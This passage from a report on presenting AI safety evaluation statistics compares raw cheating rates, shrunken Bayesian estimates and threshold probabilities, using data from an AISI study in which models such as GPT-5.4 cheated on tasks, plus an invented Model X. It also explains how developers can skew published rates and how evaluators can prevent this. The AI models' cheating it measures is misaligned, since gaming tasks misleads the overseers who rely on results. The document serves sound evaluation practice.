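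The practices are mainly meant for capability benchmarks, though NIST's draft notes that many also apply to other properties of models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), builds on the NIST draft but has a narrower scope. It advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to consider whether they have enough test items to detect the differences they care about. It leaves out jailbreak testing, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it gives no direct advice on whether to shrink a table of jailbreak or cheating rates. NIST's AI 800-3, with its mixed-effects regression, is more relevant to that question.

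### Three models in several formats

The following table compares the main options. It includes the models with the highest and lowest rates in AISI's cheating study and Model X, the invented sixth model from earlier, which cheated in 4 of 20 runs. The shrunken rates use the beta prior from AISI's five models, which has a mean of 11.0% and the weight of 214 runs. Suppose that a regulator wants to know which models cheat in more than 15% of runs, and that all the runs are independent.

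| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Mythos Preview | Model X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 67 of 475 | 37 of 475 | 4 of 20 |
| Raw rate | 14.1% | 7.8% | 20.0% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 11.3% to 17.5% | 5.7% to 10.6% | 8.1% to 41.6% |
| Shrinkage factor, s | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Shrunken rate | 13.1% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Probability above 15%, uniform prior | 31% | Under 0.1% | 80% |
| Probability above 15%, prior from the five models | 8% | Under 0.1% | 7% |

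**Raw counts with intervals** suit a reader who wants to know about one model without relying on other models' results. They are also the most useful format for other researchers, who can calculate the rest of the table from the counts and a prior of their choice. But a ranking by raw rate puts Model X first based on four runs, and many readers will look only at the order and ignore the interval that shows how uncertain it is.

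A developer can exploit this format by running few tests. Model X's interval includes the 11% average, so its developer could truthfully state that the model's cheating rate is not significantly different from the average. With 20 cheating runs in 100, the interval would be 13.3% to 28.9%, and that statement would be false. A developer can also repeat a bad test and publish only the better result. If a model's true rate is 20%, a batch of 20 runs has a 41% chance of producing a raw rate of 15% or less. The chance that at least one of two batches does so is 65%. Publishing every batch removes this advantage.

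Publishing only the shrunken rates suits a reader who wants a low total error over many models. It can also improve a ranking when the models are exchangeable but have very different numbers of runs. In this table, it moves GPT-5.4 above Model X. However, the reader can't see that Model X's 11.8% comes mostly from other models' results.

Hiding the counts also rewards developers for testing less. If a model's true cheating rate is 30%, its shrunken rate would average 24.1% with 475 runs but 12.6% with 20. The developer could cut the published rate almost in half by doing fewer runs. For this reason, shrunken rates alone are the worst of these formats for a safety report, even though they may have the lowest average error.

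Shrunken rates also understate how much models differ. In AISI's study, the standard deviation is 2.6 points for the five raw rates, an estimated 2.1 for the true rates and 1.8 for the shrunken rates. Counting the models whose shrunken rates exceed a limit therefore tends to give too low a number when the limit is well above the average. Ash and colleagues suggest publishing a separate set of estimates whose spread matches that of the true rates. In the simple normal model, this means multiplying each deviation from the average by √s instead of s. These estimates describe the group as a whole better but are less accurate for each model.

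A table that lists both rates, the prior and s lets readers see how much of each estimate comes from the model's own tests. Unless s is zero, they can also undo the shrinkage by dividing the shrunken rate's deviation from the common value by s and adding the result to the common value. The table should name the models behind the prior and state how the analyst treated repeated runs, since both choices can change s substantially.

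This format is the most useful for estimating total harm across a fleet of models. If each of the three models did a million runs, the raw rates would imply about 419,000 cheating runs and the shrunken rates about 337,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from Model X, so a company that plans to use it widely can direct its testing budget there. Estimating the total also requires weighting each model's rate by how much the model is used. George and colleagues found a related problem in Hospital Compare, which used the average hospital as its reference even though most patients went to larger, safer hospitals.

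Publishing both rates lets a developer quote the lower one. A developer whose model had no harmful outcomes in 20 runs would prefer the raw 0%, while Model X's developer would prefer the shrunken 11.8%. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the headline rate before the tests.

**The probability of exceeding a threshold** is closest to what a regulator with a fixed limit needs, and Ash and colleagues recommended publishing such probabilities for hospitals. It avoids the mistake of comparing only an average with the limit, as in the earlier case of the jailbroken model whose shrunken rate fell just below the alarm line. The regulator must still judge how high the probability should be before acting. George and colleagues' rule for calling a hospital's mortality high requires a probability of about 97.5% that its rate is above average. Under the earlier formula for weighing false alarms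 against misses, that standard makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss. Most people would want roughly the opposite ratio for a dangerous AI model.

The probability depends heavily on the prior. For Model X it is 80% with a uniform prior and 7% with the prior from the five models. The probability that Model X cheats more often than GPT-5.4 also falls, from 83% to 28%. *On the accuracy of classifying hospitals on their performance measures* compares the accuracy of similar methods for sorting hospitals into quality tiers. Here, the choice of method determines whether Model X is classified as above or below the limit. If a report gives only one probability, a developer can choose the prior that produces the one it wants. A probability also doesn't show how far a model's rate exceeds the limit, because models with rates of 25% and 90% could both have a 99% chance of exceeding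 it. The report should therefore give the probability under at least two priors, next to the counts.

When the two priors disagree this much, it is usually best to run more tests. If Model X's true rate is 20%, about 430 runs would give an 80% chance that its Wilson interval lies entirely above 15%. With 86 cheating runs in 430, the probability that Model X's true rate exceeds the 15% limit would be over 99% with the uniform prior and over 90% with the prior from the five models, so the choice of prior would no longer matter much.

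The extra tests should go to models whose position is uncertain, which are not always the ones closest to the limit. GPT-5.4's raw rate is 0.9 points below the 15% limit. If that is its true rate, having the same chance of showing that it is below the limit would take around 12,000 runs, and a regulator is unlikely to care about so small a difference. Many of the extra runs should also use new tasks.

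If the developer decides when further testing stops, it can abuse that choice by stopping after a lucky run of clean results and continuing after an unlucky one. The evaluator should set the rule for extra tests in advance and publish the counts from each stage. The developer should also not be able to retrain the model on the first tasks and present the second round as a continuation of the same test.

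### Choosing the comparison group

Any format that uses a prior lets someone choose the comparison group. In the next table, Model X's result stays at 4 cheating runs in 20, while the models used to estimate the prior vary.

| Comparison group | Common value | Weight of the prior | Estimate for Model X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 runs | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview | 10.9% | 54 runs | 13.4% |
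| Three GPT models | 12.7% | Unlimited | 12.7% |
| All five models | 11.0% | 214 runs | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | 8.4% | Unlimited | 8.4% |

The group affects the estimate through both its average and its spread. The two Claude models have low rates that differ by less than expected from chance alone, so the moment formula estimates no variation between them. Model X's estimate would then be 8.4% even if it had cheated in all 20 runs. Including Model X when fitting the prior raises its estimate only to about 9.7%. A developer with a bad result would therefore prefer a group of safe models with similar rates, while one with a very good result would prefer a widely varied group, which leaves its low rate almost unchanged.

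Adding near-copies of a model is a less obvious way to influence the estimate, because the formula counts them as separate models. For example, adding three versions of Mythos Preview, each with 37 cheating runs in 475, to the five models lowers Model X's estimate from 11.8% to 10.8%.

Developers can often give a plausible reason for a favourable group. They might argue that a model with strong safeguards belongs with other models that have them, much as George and colleagues argued that small hospitals belong together. But George and colleagues tested their grouping on hundreds of hospitals, with deaths they had left out when fitting their statistical model. Five AI models are too few for such a test, so it is hard to tell whether a developer's grouping is justified or just convenient.

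An evaluator can limit this freedom by fixing a rule before the tests, such as including every model it tested on the same tasks in the past year and counting all versions of a model as one. It should also show how the estimates change under other reasonable groups. If the change is large enough to affect a decision, as it is for Model X, the evaluator should present the raw count first.

Who picks the group also matters. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises pre-release tests for developers that include scores relative to "peer models". These comparisons can help a developer find weaknesses, but when the developer cites them publicly as evidence of safety, readers need to know who chose the peers and whether they did so before the results came in.
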